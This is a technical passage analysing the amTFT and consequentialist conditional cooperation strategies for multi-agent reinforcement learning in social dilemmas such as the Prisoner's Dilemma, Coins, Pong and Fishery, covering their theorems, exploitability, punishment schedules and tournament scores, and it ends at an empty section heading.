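which holds when δ is above 1/2. Grim trigger has the same threshold, apart from the borderline case of exactly 1/2, where cheating it and cooperating with it are worth the same. That is to be expected, since the theorem allows amTFT to punish for as long as it must, and as δ approaches 1/2 the necessary punishment becomes almost permanent.

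Because the agent follows a fixed rule, the partner faces an ordinary one-player decision problem. The partner only has to track the state of the game and the number of punishment steps left. The proof then checks whether the partner could gain by departing once from the recommended behaviour and returning to it at the next step.

Take a departure while the agent is cooperating. It earns the partner d, and it starts a punishment whose cost, discounted to the present, is

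$$\delta\left[V^2(s',\pi_1^C,\pi_2^C) - V^2(s',\pi_1^{D_kC},\pi_2^{D_kC})\right].$$

The agent chose k so that this loss exceeds d, which leaves the partner worse off overall. The theorem's requirement ensures that such a k exists. As k grows, the value of a punishment followed by cooperation approaches the value of permanent defection, and the partner's loss approaches the difference compared with d*/δ in the theorem.

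A departure during a punishment phase calls for a separate assumption about the defecting policy. For any state, any k and any other policy π^A that the partner might use during those k steps, the assumption is that

$$V^2(s,\pi_1^{D_kC},\pi_2^{D_kC}) \ge V^2(s,\pi_1^{D_kC},\pi_2^{A_kC}).$$

This is defecting-policy dominance. It means that a partner undergoing punishment can do no better than defect until the punishment ends.

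In discounted decision problems, it is enough to check single departures from the recommended behaviour. A plan with several departures follows the recommendation after its last one, so the last one counts as a single departure. Single departures never help, so removing it leaves a plan at least as good. Repeating this step removes every departure, so the original plan can do no better than the recommended behaviour. The same holds for a plan with infinitely many departures, because discounting shrinks the value of the distant ones to almost nothing.

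### What the premises leave out

Defecting-policy dominance holds automatically in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection earns more in every round and nothing carries over to the next. In a Markov game, actions can affect later play. The defecting policies form an equilibrium for a game in which both sides defect forever, but a punishment is a short period of defection followed by cooperation, and the best policy for that period may be different. A Pong player who knew that its opponent was about to resume cooperating might save its most difficult shot for the end of the punishment, so that the ball arrives when the opponent has stopped playing to win. If this earns more than the defecting policy does, the punishment reduces the partner's payoff by less than the agent calculated.

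The requirement on the two values can also fail when the partner is patient. The cooperative policies maximise the sum of the players' rewards, which need not be good for each player. Suppose that cooperation gave the agent 10 a round and the partner nothing, while mutual defection gave each of them 1. The partner would then prefer the punishment to cooperation, and no k would deter it from defecting. The theorem excludes such games by assumption. It also excludes games with several incompatible ways of cooperating, because it assumes that each player's policy from one cooperative pair works equally well with the other player's policy from any other cooperative pair.

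The theorem's remaining premises are that the agent has exact Q-functions, that no accident disturbs either player's moves, and that the partner is omniscient, meaning it understands amTFT completely and knows when a punishment begins and ends.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much depends on the last two. Suppose two copies of amTFT with k = 2 play each other, and the first defects once by accident. The second punishes it for two rounds. If each copy mistakes the other's punishment for a new offence and punishes it in turn, they never cooperate in the same round again. Each earns 5, 1 and 0 in some order over every three rounds, an average of 2 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a partner that would have recognised the first punishment and waited for it to end.

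### A constant defector and the agent's losses

Theorem 1 describes what is best for the partner. It does not cover the agent's own payoff against a partner who ignores its interests, which has to be worked out separately.

With k = 2, a constant defector repeatedly earns 5, 1, 1, an average of 7/3 a round. This is less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating, as the theorem implies, but well above the 1 from mutual defection. The agent earns 0, 1, 1, an average of 2/3, when it could have earned 1 by defecting throughout. Every three rounds, for as long as the game continues, it loses 1 point compared with constant defection and falls another 5 points behind its partner.

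Tit-for-tat loses only 1 point in total to the same partner, because after the first defection it waits for the partner to cooperate. amTFT returns to cooperation on a timer, so the defector can exploit it again every third round without having to cooperate. In terms of the five properties set out earlier, amTFT gives its partner an incentive to cooperate and limits its loss per round to a pure defector, but it limits neither its total shortfall from the security level nor its partner's lead.

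A longer punishment reduces the loss to 1/(k + 1) a round without stopping its growth. The remedy that Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest, harsher punishment after each relapse, amounts to raising α each time. They do not fix a schedule, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Punishment lengths against a constant defector | Total loss after 1,000 rounds | Total loss after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
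| Always 2 | 334 | 333,334 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on | 43 | 1,412 |
| α = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with δ at 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

In the second row, the total loss grows without limit, roughly with the square root of the game's length. This is faster than under the doubling punishments considered earlier.

The last row does have a limit. With δ at 0.9, permanent mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff by 20 in present value, and no punishment available to the agent can lower it further. The first eight offences lead to punishments of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 15 and 21 rounds. At the ninth, α times d/δ reaches 20, so no finite punishment is sufficient, and the agent must either defect permanently or abandon the schedule. If it defects permanently, it becomes a grim trigger that tolerates eight offences. The total loss then stops at 9 points, but an honest partner who is wrongly accused nine times also loses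 the agent's cooperation permanently.

### From the theorem to a working agent

The agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich tested differs from the one in the theorem. It uses learned policies instead of ideal ones. It also adds up the debits and starts punishing only when the total passes a threshold, rather than punishing every positive debit, because small ones keep appearing even when the partner is behaving well. The punishment lasts long enough to cancel the total, and the agent then returns to cooperation with the total reset to zero.

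To estimate a debit, the agent can train a network to approximate the Q-function or use rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. It runs two batches of rollouts from the current state. In one, the simulated partner takes the action that the real partner took, and in the other it takes the cooperative action. Both simulated players then follow their cooperative policies, and the difference between the partner's average rewards in the two batches is the estimated debit. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the Q-function can be hard to train, that rollouts take a lot of computation, and that the method needs very precise estimates. Rollouts also require a simulator that can restart the game from any position.

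With these changes, the theorem no longer applies to the agent, even when every estimate is perfect. If the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 3, for example, one defection brings the total to 2 and goes unpunished. A partner that defects once and never again therefore gains 2 points, so unbroken cooperation is no longer its best response.

The threshold also makes a constant defector more expensive. Suppose that m defections in a row are needed to trigger a punishment. Without discounting, they earn the defector 2m more than cooperation would have done, and each round of punishment takes back 2, so the punishment must last m + 1 rounds. The agent earns 0 in m rounds out of every 2m + 1 and 1 in the rest. Its loss per round is

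$$\frac{m}{2m+1},$$

which is 1/3 when m is 1, 2/5 when m is 2, and close to 1/2 when m is large. The defector averages 3 − 2/(2m + 1), so the advantage of cooperating over constant defection shrinks from 2/3 of a point a round towards nothing. A tolerant agent thus has a weaker deterrent as well as larger losses, unless it raises α to compensate.

The theorem still gives a reason to expect the design to work when the estimates are good and the threshold is low, but experiments are needed to tell whether a particular trained agent has the promised properties.

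### Three scores for three promises

Lerer and Peysakhovich turn each of their three promises into a number. Write S₁(X, Y) for the average total reward of player 1, and S₂(X, Y) for that of player 2, when player 1 uses strategy X and player 2 uses strategy Y. C and D stand for the trained cooperative and defecting policies. The scores of a strategy X are

$$\text{SelfMatch}(X) = S_1(X,X)$$
$$\text{Safety}(X) = S_1(X,D) - S_1(D,D)$$
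$$\text{IncentC}(X) = S_2(X,C) - S_2(X,D)$$

SelfMatch is what the strategy earns against a copy of itself. Safety is what it earns against a defector minus what a defector earns against a defector, so a negative score means the strategy does worse than defecting would. IncentC is how much more a partner earns against the strategy by using the cooperative policy instead of the defecting one, and it should be positive.

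A hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma show how familiar strategies score:

| | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | −100 | −200 |
| Always defect | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Grim trigger | 300 | −1 | 196 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 300 | −2 | 192 |
| amTFT with k = 2 | 300 | −34 | 64 |

By these numbers tit-for-two-tats is nearly as good as grim trigger and much better than amTFT. Yet a partner can exploit tit-for-two-tats by alternating between defection and cooperation, and the scores do not register it because they involve only three kinds of partner: a copy, a pure cooperator and a pure defector. A positive IncentC is therefore necessary for the third promise but far from sufficient. Theorem 1 covers every possible partner of an idealised agent, while the tournament covers a few partners of a real one. (The paper goes some way towards closing this gap by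 training a fresh selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent.)

amTFT's Safety score also depends on the length of the games. In games of 1,000 rounds it would be −334, while grim trigger's would still be −1. A modest loss in a tournament of short games is therefore not evidence that amTFT's losses have a fixed limit.

### The tournament in Coins

In Coins, the scores came out as follows. The first two rows follow from the payoffs of the trained policies given earlier.

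| | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defecting policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Two amTFT agents earn 93 per cent of what two unconditional cooperators earn. An ideal amTFT would lose nothing when both players intend to cooperate, so the shortfall probably comes from punishments that neither player deserved.

Against a defector, amTFT scores −14, compared with −56 for a pure cooperator and 2 for another defector. Measured from the defector's score, amTFT's loss is 28 per cent of the pure cooperator's, as if it had cooperated for a little over a quarter of the game and defected for the rest. The proportion is similar, one third, for the ideal agent with k = 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

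The change in IncentC is the most important result for the third promise. A partner of an unconditional cooperator gains 41 by switching from cooperation to defection, whereas a partner of amTFT loses 33. If a cooperative partner of amTFT earns roughly what a copy of amTFT would, a defector still earns about 30, far more than the 2 it would get from another defector.

### Conflicting figures for Pong

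The results for the Pong Player's Dilemma are harder to read, because Lerer and Peysakhovich report them in two places that do not agree. Their summary table gives amTFT a SelfMatch of −2, a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5. The appendix has a matrix with the payoffs of every strategy against every other, from which a reader can calculate the scores. It implies a Safety of −4 and an IncentC of 0. (The captions of the Coins and Pong matrices are also swapped, but the size of the payoffs shows which is which.)

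Rounding cannot account for the difference. If the matrix entries are rounded to whole numbers, each score calculated from them could be off by at most 1, too little to turn −4 into −1 or 0 into 2.5.

A later experiment provides a third set of figures. Peysakhovich and Lerer took the same 18 pairs of trained Pong agents, built amTFT agents from them by the same procedure and ran a new tournament with games of fixed length. They report −1.6, −5.2 and 2.6:

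| amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich, summary table | −1 | 2.5 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich, payoff matrix | −4 | 0 |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | −5.2 | 2.6 |

The later Safety figure is closer to the matrix and the later IncentC figure is closer to the summary table, so the comparison does not show that either version is entirely correct. It does suggest that the loss of 1 point is too favourable.

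In all three versions, amTFT is much safer than unconditional cooperation, which scores −19 on Safety in the first tournament and −18.4 in the second. The versions differ on the partner's incentive to cooperate. If the matrix is right, a partner in the first tournament earned as much by defecting as by cooperating, and the third promise narrowly failed in Pong. The later result suggests a small positive incentive, but it comes from the same trained policies, so we can't tell from it whether new training runs would also produce one.

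Even 2.5 points is a small margin in this game, where defecting against an unconditional cooperator earns 14 points more than cooperating. The punishments in amTFT cancel that gain with little to spare because the agent is designed to look for the shortest punishment that makes defection unprofitable. An error that makes the debits slightly too small could eliminate the margin.

### Why grim trigger collapsed

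Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a version of grim trigger, which ended up behaving much like a pure defector in the tournaments, even when its partner was a copy of itself. In theory it is better than amTFT, because it deters any partner whom amTFT can deter, its total loss to a defector has a fixed limit, and it does not have to calculate the length of a punishment.

Learned policies and estimated debits are never exact, so even two cooperative agents will sooner or later do something that looks like a defection, and grim trigger cannot recover from it. If a false alarm occurs once in 1,000 steps on average, the chance of avoiding one is about 37 per cent over 1,000 steps and less than 1 per cent over 5,000. An agent that punishes for ten steps after each false alarm would spend only about 1 per cent of its time punishing, provided that its partner does not retaliate.

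The timed return to cooperation thus lets amTFT keep cooperating with an honest partner in Coins and Pong, although amTFT also loses a point every third round because of it against a constant defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

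## Judging by one's own rewards: a guarantee that holds only in the long run

amTFT has to see every action its partner takes and estimate what each one was worth to the partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a second agent for games in which this is impossible, either because the partner is out of sight or because nobody can work out the consequences of a single action. The agent looks only at its own rewards. If they have been about as high as mutual cooperation should make them, it cooperates, and if they have been lower, it defects. The strategy's name is consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), because the agent judges its partner by results.

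### A threshold between two averages

CCC uses the same kinds of policy as amTFT, π^C and π^D, from the same cooperative and selfish training. In place of a debit, it keeps track of its average reward per step since the game began. Write ρ_CC for the agent's long-run average when both players cooperate, ρ_CD for its average when it cooperates and the partner defects, and ρ_DD for its average when both defect. The threshold is

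$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

The agent plays π^C while its average reward is above T and π^D otherwise. The slack α is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α that lengthens amTFT's punishments. With α near 0, the agent cooperates only if it averages almost the full reward of mutual cooperation, and with α near 1, it cooperates almost regardless of what its partner does.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so T is 3(1 − α), or 2.7 when α is 0.1. If the agent starts by cooperating with a partner that always defects, it earns 0 in the first round. Its average stays below 2.7, so it defects in every later round and earns 1 each time. Compared with defecting from the start, it loses 1 point in total, as grim trigger does, while amTFT with two-round punishments loses 1 point every three rounds.

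Unlike grim trigger, CCC can return to cooperation. The partner has to lift the agent's average reward back over the threshold by cooperating while the agent still defects, which earns the agent 5 a round and the partner nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". The longer the two have been defecting, the more rounds the apology takes. After 100 rounds of mutual defection, the partner needs 74 rounds of one-sided cooperation to bring the agent's average from 1 to 2.7.

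### The assumptions

The theorem about CCC concerns undiscounted long-run averages in social dilemmas, and it needs four further assumptions.

Reward ergodicity means that, for any pair of policies, each player's average reward converges with probability 1 to a rate that does not depend on the game's starting state. A game in which two players can permanently empty a lake of fish would violate this condition, because two careful players would earn a steady income if the lake started stocked and nothing if it started empty.

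As in amTFT's theorem, the cooperative policies must be exchangeable. The defecting policies must form an equilibrium and give both players lower rewards than cooperation does.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that the agent never lowers its average reward by mixing some defection into its play against a partner who always cooperates. This holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each defection against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, but it can fail when cooperation takes several steps. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, so an agent that keeps switching may stay in the middle and earn nothing. They suggest a variant in which the agent starts to defect at a lower threshold and resumes cooperation at a higher one. The total reward needed to get from one threshold to the other grows with the length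 of the game, so the agent switches less and less often. The assumption then has to hold only when the agent follows each policy for a long stretch.

### The two clauses and their proofs

Peysakhovich and Lerer's Theorem 1 has two clauses:

1. If the partner plays π^C, both players' long-run averages are those of mutual cooperation.
2. If the partner's policy gives the agent less than T in the long run, the partner's own long-run average is at most what mutual defection pays, which is less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

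The proof of the first clause has to show that the agent recovers from an unlucky start, because random rewards can put it below its threshold even when its partner always cooperates. With such a partner, the agent's average reward tends to at least ρ_CC, even if the agent sometimes defects. Since ρ_CC is greater than T, the agent's total reward after t steps eventually exceeds tT by more than any given amount.

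If both players cooperate from some point on, ergodicity implies that, for any probability below 1, there is a number of steps t₀ after which the agent's average reward since that point stays above T with at least that probability. The average can therefore fall below T only during the first t₀ steps, and because rewards are bounded, so is the shortfall. Once the agent's lead over the threshold exceeds the largest possible shortfall, it will almost certainly never fall below the threshold again. The agent defects only a finite number of times, which does not affect its long-run average reward.

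The second clause has a shorter proof. If the agent's average converges to a value below T, then after some step it stays below T and the agent always plays π^D. Because the defecting policies form an equilibrium, the partner cannot do better than mutual defection.

The theorem's first clause applies to a partner who cooperates unconditionally, whereas a second CCC agent cooperates only while its average reward is above its threshold. If bad luck pushes two copies below their thresholds at the same time, both defect, neither returns to cooperation, and their average rewards drift towards the average for mutual defection. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that copies cooperate with each other, and the evidence that they do comes from experiments.

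### A partner who defects one time in ten

The second clause covers only partners who push the agent below its threshold, and a self-interested partner has no reason to do that. Suppose a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects in a fraction f of the rounds and the agent cooperates in all of them. Their averages are

$$\text{agent: } 3(1-f), \qquad \text{partner: } 3(1-f)+5f = 3+2f.$$

With α at 0.1, the agent's average stays above 2.7 as long as f is less than 0.1. A partner who defects in just under a tenth of the rounds therefore earns almost 3.2, compared with 3 for full cooperation. The partner needs no memory or planning, since defecting at random 9 per cent of the time yields 3.18. A partner can gain in this way for every α above 0, so full cooperation is never quite the best response to CCC in this game.

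The gain has a limit. In every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner's payoff is at most 5 minus two thirds of the agent's payoff. (It is exactly that when the agent cooperates, and less when the agent defects.) Whenever the agent's average is at least 3(1 − α), the partner's average is therefore at most

$$5 - \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 3(1-\alpha) = 3 + 2\alpha.$$

While the agent's average is below the threshold, the agent defects and the partner earns at most 1 a round, so it cannot raise its average above that limit. In the long run no partner can gain more than 2α a round over full cooperation:

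| α | Threshold | Most a partner can average | Agent's average against that partner | Constant defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.85 | 3.1 | 2.85 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 3.8 |

A test against a pure defector would measure the value in the last column. That value is the same for the first three agents, although a clever partner can take ten times as much from the third as from the first.

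Peysakhovich and Lerer also state that, against a partner who learns to best-respond, CCC can always secure at least the payoff of mutual defection in the long run. This needs a condition on α. When α is 0.8 the threshold is 0.6, and a best-responding partner defects almost 80 per cent of the time and leaves the agent with 0.6 a round, when it could have earned 1 by always defecting. For the claim to hold, the threshold must be no lower than the payoff from mutual defection:

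$$\alpha \le \frac{\rho_{CC}-\rho_{DD}}{\rho_{CC}-\rho_{CD}},$$

which is 2/3 here. With a larger α, the second clause of the theorem is still true but applies to nobody. An agent whose average drops below 0.6 defects and earns at least 1 a round, which brings its average back up, so no partner can hold it down there. Above 5/6, even constant defection pays the partner more than cooperation.

With a sensible α, CCC does well on some of the five properties set out earlier. Its total in the Prisoner's Dilemma never falls more than 1 point below the security level, and it loses only 1 point to a partner who defects from the start. But if a partner exploits the slack at α = 0.1, the partner's lead grows by about half a point every round, without limit.

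### Saved-up credit and averages that never settle

Because CCC's average covers the whole game, a partner can also cooperate for a long time and then defect many times in a row. After 900 rounds of mutual cooperation the agent has 2,700 points, and the partner can defect 100 times before the agent's average falls to 2.7. After 9,000 rounds it can defect 1,000 times. A partner who knew when the game would end could save all its defections for the last tenth of the game.

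A patient enough partner can keep the agent's average from ever converging, and the second clause does not cover this case because its proof assumes convergence. Suppose the agent's average is 2.6 and α is 0.1. The partner apologises until the average reaches 2.7, cooperates until it reaches 2.9, then defects until it falls to 2.6, with the agent also defecting once the average is back at 2.7. The partner then starts again, and each cycle is about 3.6 times as long as the one before. The agent's average repeatedly falls below its threshold, yet the partner's average stays between about 2.8 and 3.1, far above the limit of 1 that the clause sets for partners it does cover. (The limit of 3 + 2α still applies.) Peysakhovich and Lerer define a policy as a function of the current observation alone, which rules out a partner who tracks the agent's average in this way. Strictly speaking, it also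 rules out CCC, whose behaviour depends on its past rewards.

More recent work on statistical tests faces both problems and accounts for them in its theorems. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the players agree to choose their moves with certain probabilities but see only the moves, not the probabilities. Each player tests whether the others are keeping to the agreement and punishes forever once the test rejects that hypothesis. A small enough deviation may never trigger punishment, so the theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, with an explicit allowance for what a player can gain from such a deviation.

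One of their tests accumulates evidence over the whole game. It keeps the chance of ever punishing an honest player below a chosen level, but its guarantee applies only to partners who deviate in the same way at every step. Another test starts afresh with each block of rounds, so it can handle partners whose behaviour changes, but it no longer limits the chance of a false punishment over the whole game. CCC's lifetime average is closer to the first test, and a partner who saves up credit exploits the kind of change in behaviour that the first test's guarantee does not cover.

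### Hostile partners and short games

Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that CCC offers no general protection against a partner who wants to destroy value rather than gain it. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a defecting agent always gets at least 1. Suppose the partner had a third move that gave the agent −10 and the partner 0, and the agent had a third move that gave it 0.5 whatever the partner did. Mutual defection would still be an equilibrium, and a self-interested partner would never use the destructive move. Against a partner who always used it, CCC would switch to defection and get −10 a round, although its own third move would have given it 0.5. The second clause of the theorem would still hold, since this partner gets less than it would from mutual defection.

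They also point out that the theorem says nothing about games of finite length. Over a few hundred steps, an honest partner's cooperative policy may not quite match the agent's, the starting position matters, and rewards vary by chance. The working version of CCC therefore compares its total reward with a threshold that changes from step to step. Alongside the real game, the agent simulates 32 games between two cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a defector. At step t the threshold is

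$$\hat T_t = (1-\alpha)\,\bar R_{CC}(t) + \alpha\,\bar R_{CD}(t),$$

where R̄_CD(t) is the cooperator's average total so far against a defector. R̄_CC(t) is a low percentile of the totals between cooperators, for instance the 10th, so that nine in ten of the simulated honest games are above it. A lower percentile or a larger α spares more honest partners and lets more defectors through. An agent could also compute the thresholds once, before it plays anyone.

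### Fishery

The main experiment uses Fishery, a game that amTFT cannot play. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, each on a five-by-five grid, and neither can see the other's side. Young fish appear at random and swim towards the opposite side, maturing on the way. An agent catches a fish by moving onto it, and gets 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. Agents cooperate by letting young fish go so that their partner can catch them once they mature. The only sign that a partner is cooperating is the arrival of mature fish.

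Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents with selfish rewards and 50 with shared rewards, for 40,000 games. Algorithms that estimate the value of each position failed to learn cooperation, but a method that adjusts the policy directly, without such estimates, worked. They suggest the first group probably failed because an agent without memory sees the same empty water whether it has just eaten a young fish or just let one swim across to its partner, although the two cases differ greatly in value to the pair.

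In a first trial of 22 match-ups, CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors. A tournament followed, in which agents played games of 1,000 steps against partners they had not trained with. Peysakhovich and Lerer scored the strategies on the same three measures as amTFT:

| Fishery | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 141 | −36 | −31 |
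| Defecting policy | 64 | 0 | −34 |
| CCC | 125 | −3 | 64 |

Defecting gains an agent 31 points if its partner is an unconditional cooperator, but loses it 64 if its partner is CCC. Against a defector, CCC earns only 3 points less than another defector would, while an unconditional cooperator's shortfall is twelve times as large. Two CCC agents earn 89 per cent of what two unconditional cooperators do, and false alarms probably account for most of the difference.

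These scores allow only a rough estimate of how much a partner could gain by using the slack. They imply that a cooperator earns 28 against a defector, so with α at 0.05, the value in the paper's example of a Fishery threshold, the slack lets the agent's total drop by about 6 points in a game. If a partner's gain from partial defection is proportional to the agent's loss, the partner gains about 1.5 points, or 1 per cent of what it earns from cooperation. The percentile in the threshold adds to this, but at such settings the temptation is small. The payoffs also imply that the mutual-defection floor holds in Fishery only if α is below about 0.68. In the Pong Player's Dilemma the limit is about 0.24, because a lone cooperator loses so much that even a modest α lowers the threshold below the payoff from mutual defection.

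### Pong, and Pong with rare losses

CCC can also play games in which everything is visible. In Coins, on a larger eight-by-eight board and with ten trained copies of each type of policy, Peysakhovich and Lerer found it as effective as strategies that examine the partner's actions. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, it scored slightly better than amTFT on all three measures and used far less computation.

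They then changed one rule. In the risky version, a player who concedes a point loses 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, instead of always losing 2. The average loss is the same, so they kept the policies already trained for the ordinary game. Games lasted 1,000 steps:

| | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong: cooperative policy | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Ordinary Pong: CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
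| Ordinary Pong: amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong: cooperative policy | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky Pong: CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong: amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

CCC's loss to a defector rises from a quarter of the unconditional cooperator's loss to about half. The partner, which previously did better by cooperating with CCC, now earns 5.7 points more by defecting. The third promise fails outright, even though this game satisfies the theorem's assumptions as well as ordinary Pong does.

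This is because CCC cannot react to a loss before it happens. A defector scores about 12 points against a cooperator in a game of this length. On average, the first 20-point loss comes only with the tenth of these points, and there is about a 28 per cent chance that none of the 12 causes a loss. Until the first loss, the agent's record looks the same as it would with a cooperative partner, so the agent keeps cooperating. By the time it can detect the defection from its rewards, most of the game may be over. The same delay would hardly matter in a game a hundred times as long, which is consistent with the theorem.

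amTFT looks at the shot instead. The partner still gains 1 point each time it scores, whether or not the agent pays for it, so the debit is the same as before. The punishment also costs the partner as much on average, although the agent needs larger batches of simulated games to estimate that cost, because the simulated losses now vary so widely. amTFT's incentive score is almost unchanged, but its score against a copy of itself fell from −1.6 to −3.6. The published scores have no margins of error, and with single losses of 20 points some of that fall could be chance.

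Peysakhovich and Lerer compare CCC and amTFT with people judging someone who divides money by rolling one of two dice. One die usually gives an even split and the other an unfair one. CCC would blame a person who rolled the fair die and got an unlucky result, while amTFT would look at which die the person chose. In experiments, people rely heavily on the result. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents for social dilemmas will have to combine both kinds of evidence.

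A recent agent does something of the sort. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, assume that an agent can see its partner's actions but only its own rewards. At each step the agent estimates how much less the partner's action was worth to it than a cooperative action would have been. Call this shortfall δ_t (it is not a discount factor). The agent keeps a running score,

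$$G_t = \max\{0,\; G_{t-1} + \delta_t\},$$

and when the score passes a threshold, it defects for a fixed number of steps and resets the score to zero. Since δ_t is an estimate of future reward, the agent need not wait for a loss to arrive. And because the score cannot go below zero, a partner cannot save up credit by behaving well for a long time.

Morri and colleagues tested the agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector earned 4 instead of 5. Its partner learned by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Two PPO learners playing each other ended up both defecting, with a joint payoff of 2 a round. A PPO learner facing the switching agent ended up cooperating, and the pair earned 5.99 a round out of a possible 6. No theorem supports this result. A partner who always stops just short of the threshold still goes unpunished, and a PPO learner that settles on cooperation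 may not have learned to exploit this.

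## Cooperating with a copy and cooperating with another cooperator

The first claim about a conditional cooperator is that it will cooperate with a copy of itself. This largely holds for amTFT in Coins and CCC in Fishery, where pairs of copies earned about nine tenths of what unconditional cooperators earn. But an agent deployed among strangers will mostly meet conditional cooperators that other people designed. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not test every such partner, so they used an agent's score against a copy to indicate how it would do with other conditional cooperators.

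A copy is an unusually easy partner for amTFT to cooperate with. Both copies maximise the same measure of joint payoff, so the same behaviour counts as cooperation for each. They also use the same model of the game, including both players' rewards, apply the same test and calculate punishments in the same way. What one copy does when it is trying to cooperate will therefore usually pass the other's test.

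Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament shows what can happen when two agents use different tests for defection. Their version of grim trigger counts any action that its own cooperative policy would not have chosen as a defection. In Coins, amTFT earned −14 against grim trigger, which earned 33, almost the same result as when amTFT plays a pure defector. Grim trigger is an extreme case, since it fails even with a copy of itself, but amTFT's high score against its own copy did not predict this result.

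### Separate training runs

An agent's partner may be an exact copy, the product of a separate training run of the same algorithm, or someone else's design. Researchers call a match between agents trained together "self-play" and a match between agents trained separately "cross-play". *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses "cross-play" only for agents from separate runs of one algorithm, and "inter-algorithm cross-play" for agents trained with different algorithms.

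Agents from separate training runs can be compatible if their designers agree on a suitable algorithm. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested Other-Play, an algorithm meant to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, in a game where both players receive the same reward. They wrote 22 implementations and discarded the 11 whose agents played badly even in self-play. Agents from separate runs of one implementation scored 4.89 on average, and agents from different implementations scored 4.85, which is well within the margin of error. However, amTFT has no comparable safeguard against such conventions, and players in a social dilemma do not share a reward.

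In social dilemmas, many tests of "cooperation with itself" pair agents from the same training run. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained eight agents per game and matched each one only with the partner from its own run. In a game where two language models exchange messages and then divide coins, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, so a quarter of the self-play matches involved greedy agents. If two different agents were drawn at random from the eight, the pair would include at least one greedy agent 46 per cent of the time. CCC's score in Fishery is better evidence because those agents faced partners they had not trained with.

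### The exchangeability premise

amTFT's theorem rules out incompatible ways of cooperating by assumption. Let Π^C be the set of all pairs of cooperative policies, meaning those that maximise the sum of the players' rewards. Cooperative policies are exchangeable if two conditions hold. First, any mixture of two cooperative pairs is also cooperative:

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2)\in\Pi^C \ \text{ and } \ (\pi_1',\pi_2')\in\Pi^C \quad\Rightarrow\quad (\pi_1,\pi_2')\in\Pi^C$$

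Second, every cooperative pair divides the total reward between the players in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that without this premise the players must also coordinate on how to cooperate and how to share the gains.

The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies the premise, since only mutual cooperation yields the highest total payoff of 6. The premise fails in Bach or Stravinsky, where two players each choose a concert and receive a payoff only if they choose the same one. If they receive 3 and 2 at Bach and 2 and 3 at Stravinsky, both concerts maximise the total. If one player then cooperates by choosing Bach and the other by choosing Stravinsky, both receive nothing.

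In this symmetric version, a shared coin toss offers an obvious way out. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, therefore use an asymmetric one:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum of payoffs is now 5 for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky, so two agents that maximise the sum will both choose Bach. But other measures are also impartial, meaning that they do not depend on which player is which. A designer who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose Stravinsky. One who maximises the product of the payoffs will choose a shared coin toss, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. If policies that maximise any of these measures count as cooperative, exchangeability fails.

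Suppose player 1 is an amTFT agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs and player 2 is one that maximises the smaller payoff. Player 1 goes to Bach and player 2 to Stravinsky, and both earn 0. Player 1 calculates that player 2 would have earned 1 at Bach, so the debit is 0 − 1 = −1. Player 2 calculates a debit of 0 − 2 = −2. Neither debit is positive, so neither agent punishes the other or changes its behaviour, and both earn 0 in every round.

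Each agent thus earns less than its security level for as long as the game lasts. Player 1 could secure 4/3 a round by choosing Bach one time in three, and player 2 could secure 2/3 by choosing it two times in three. Neither agent is exploiting the other, and a test against a defector would not reveal the problem.

### Four games and two measures

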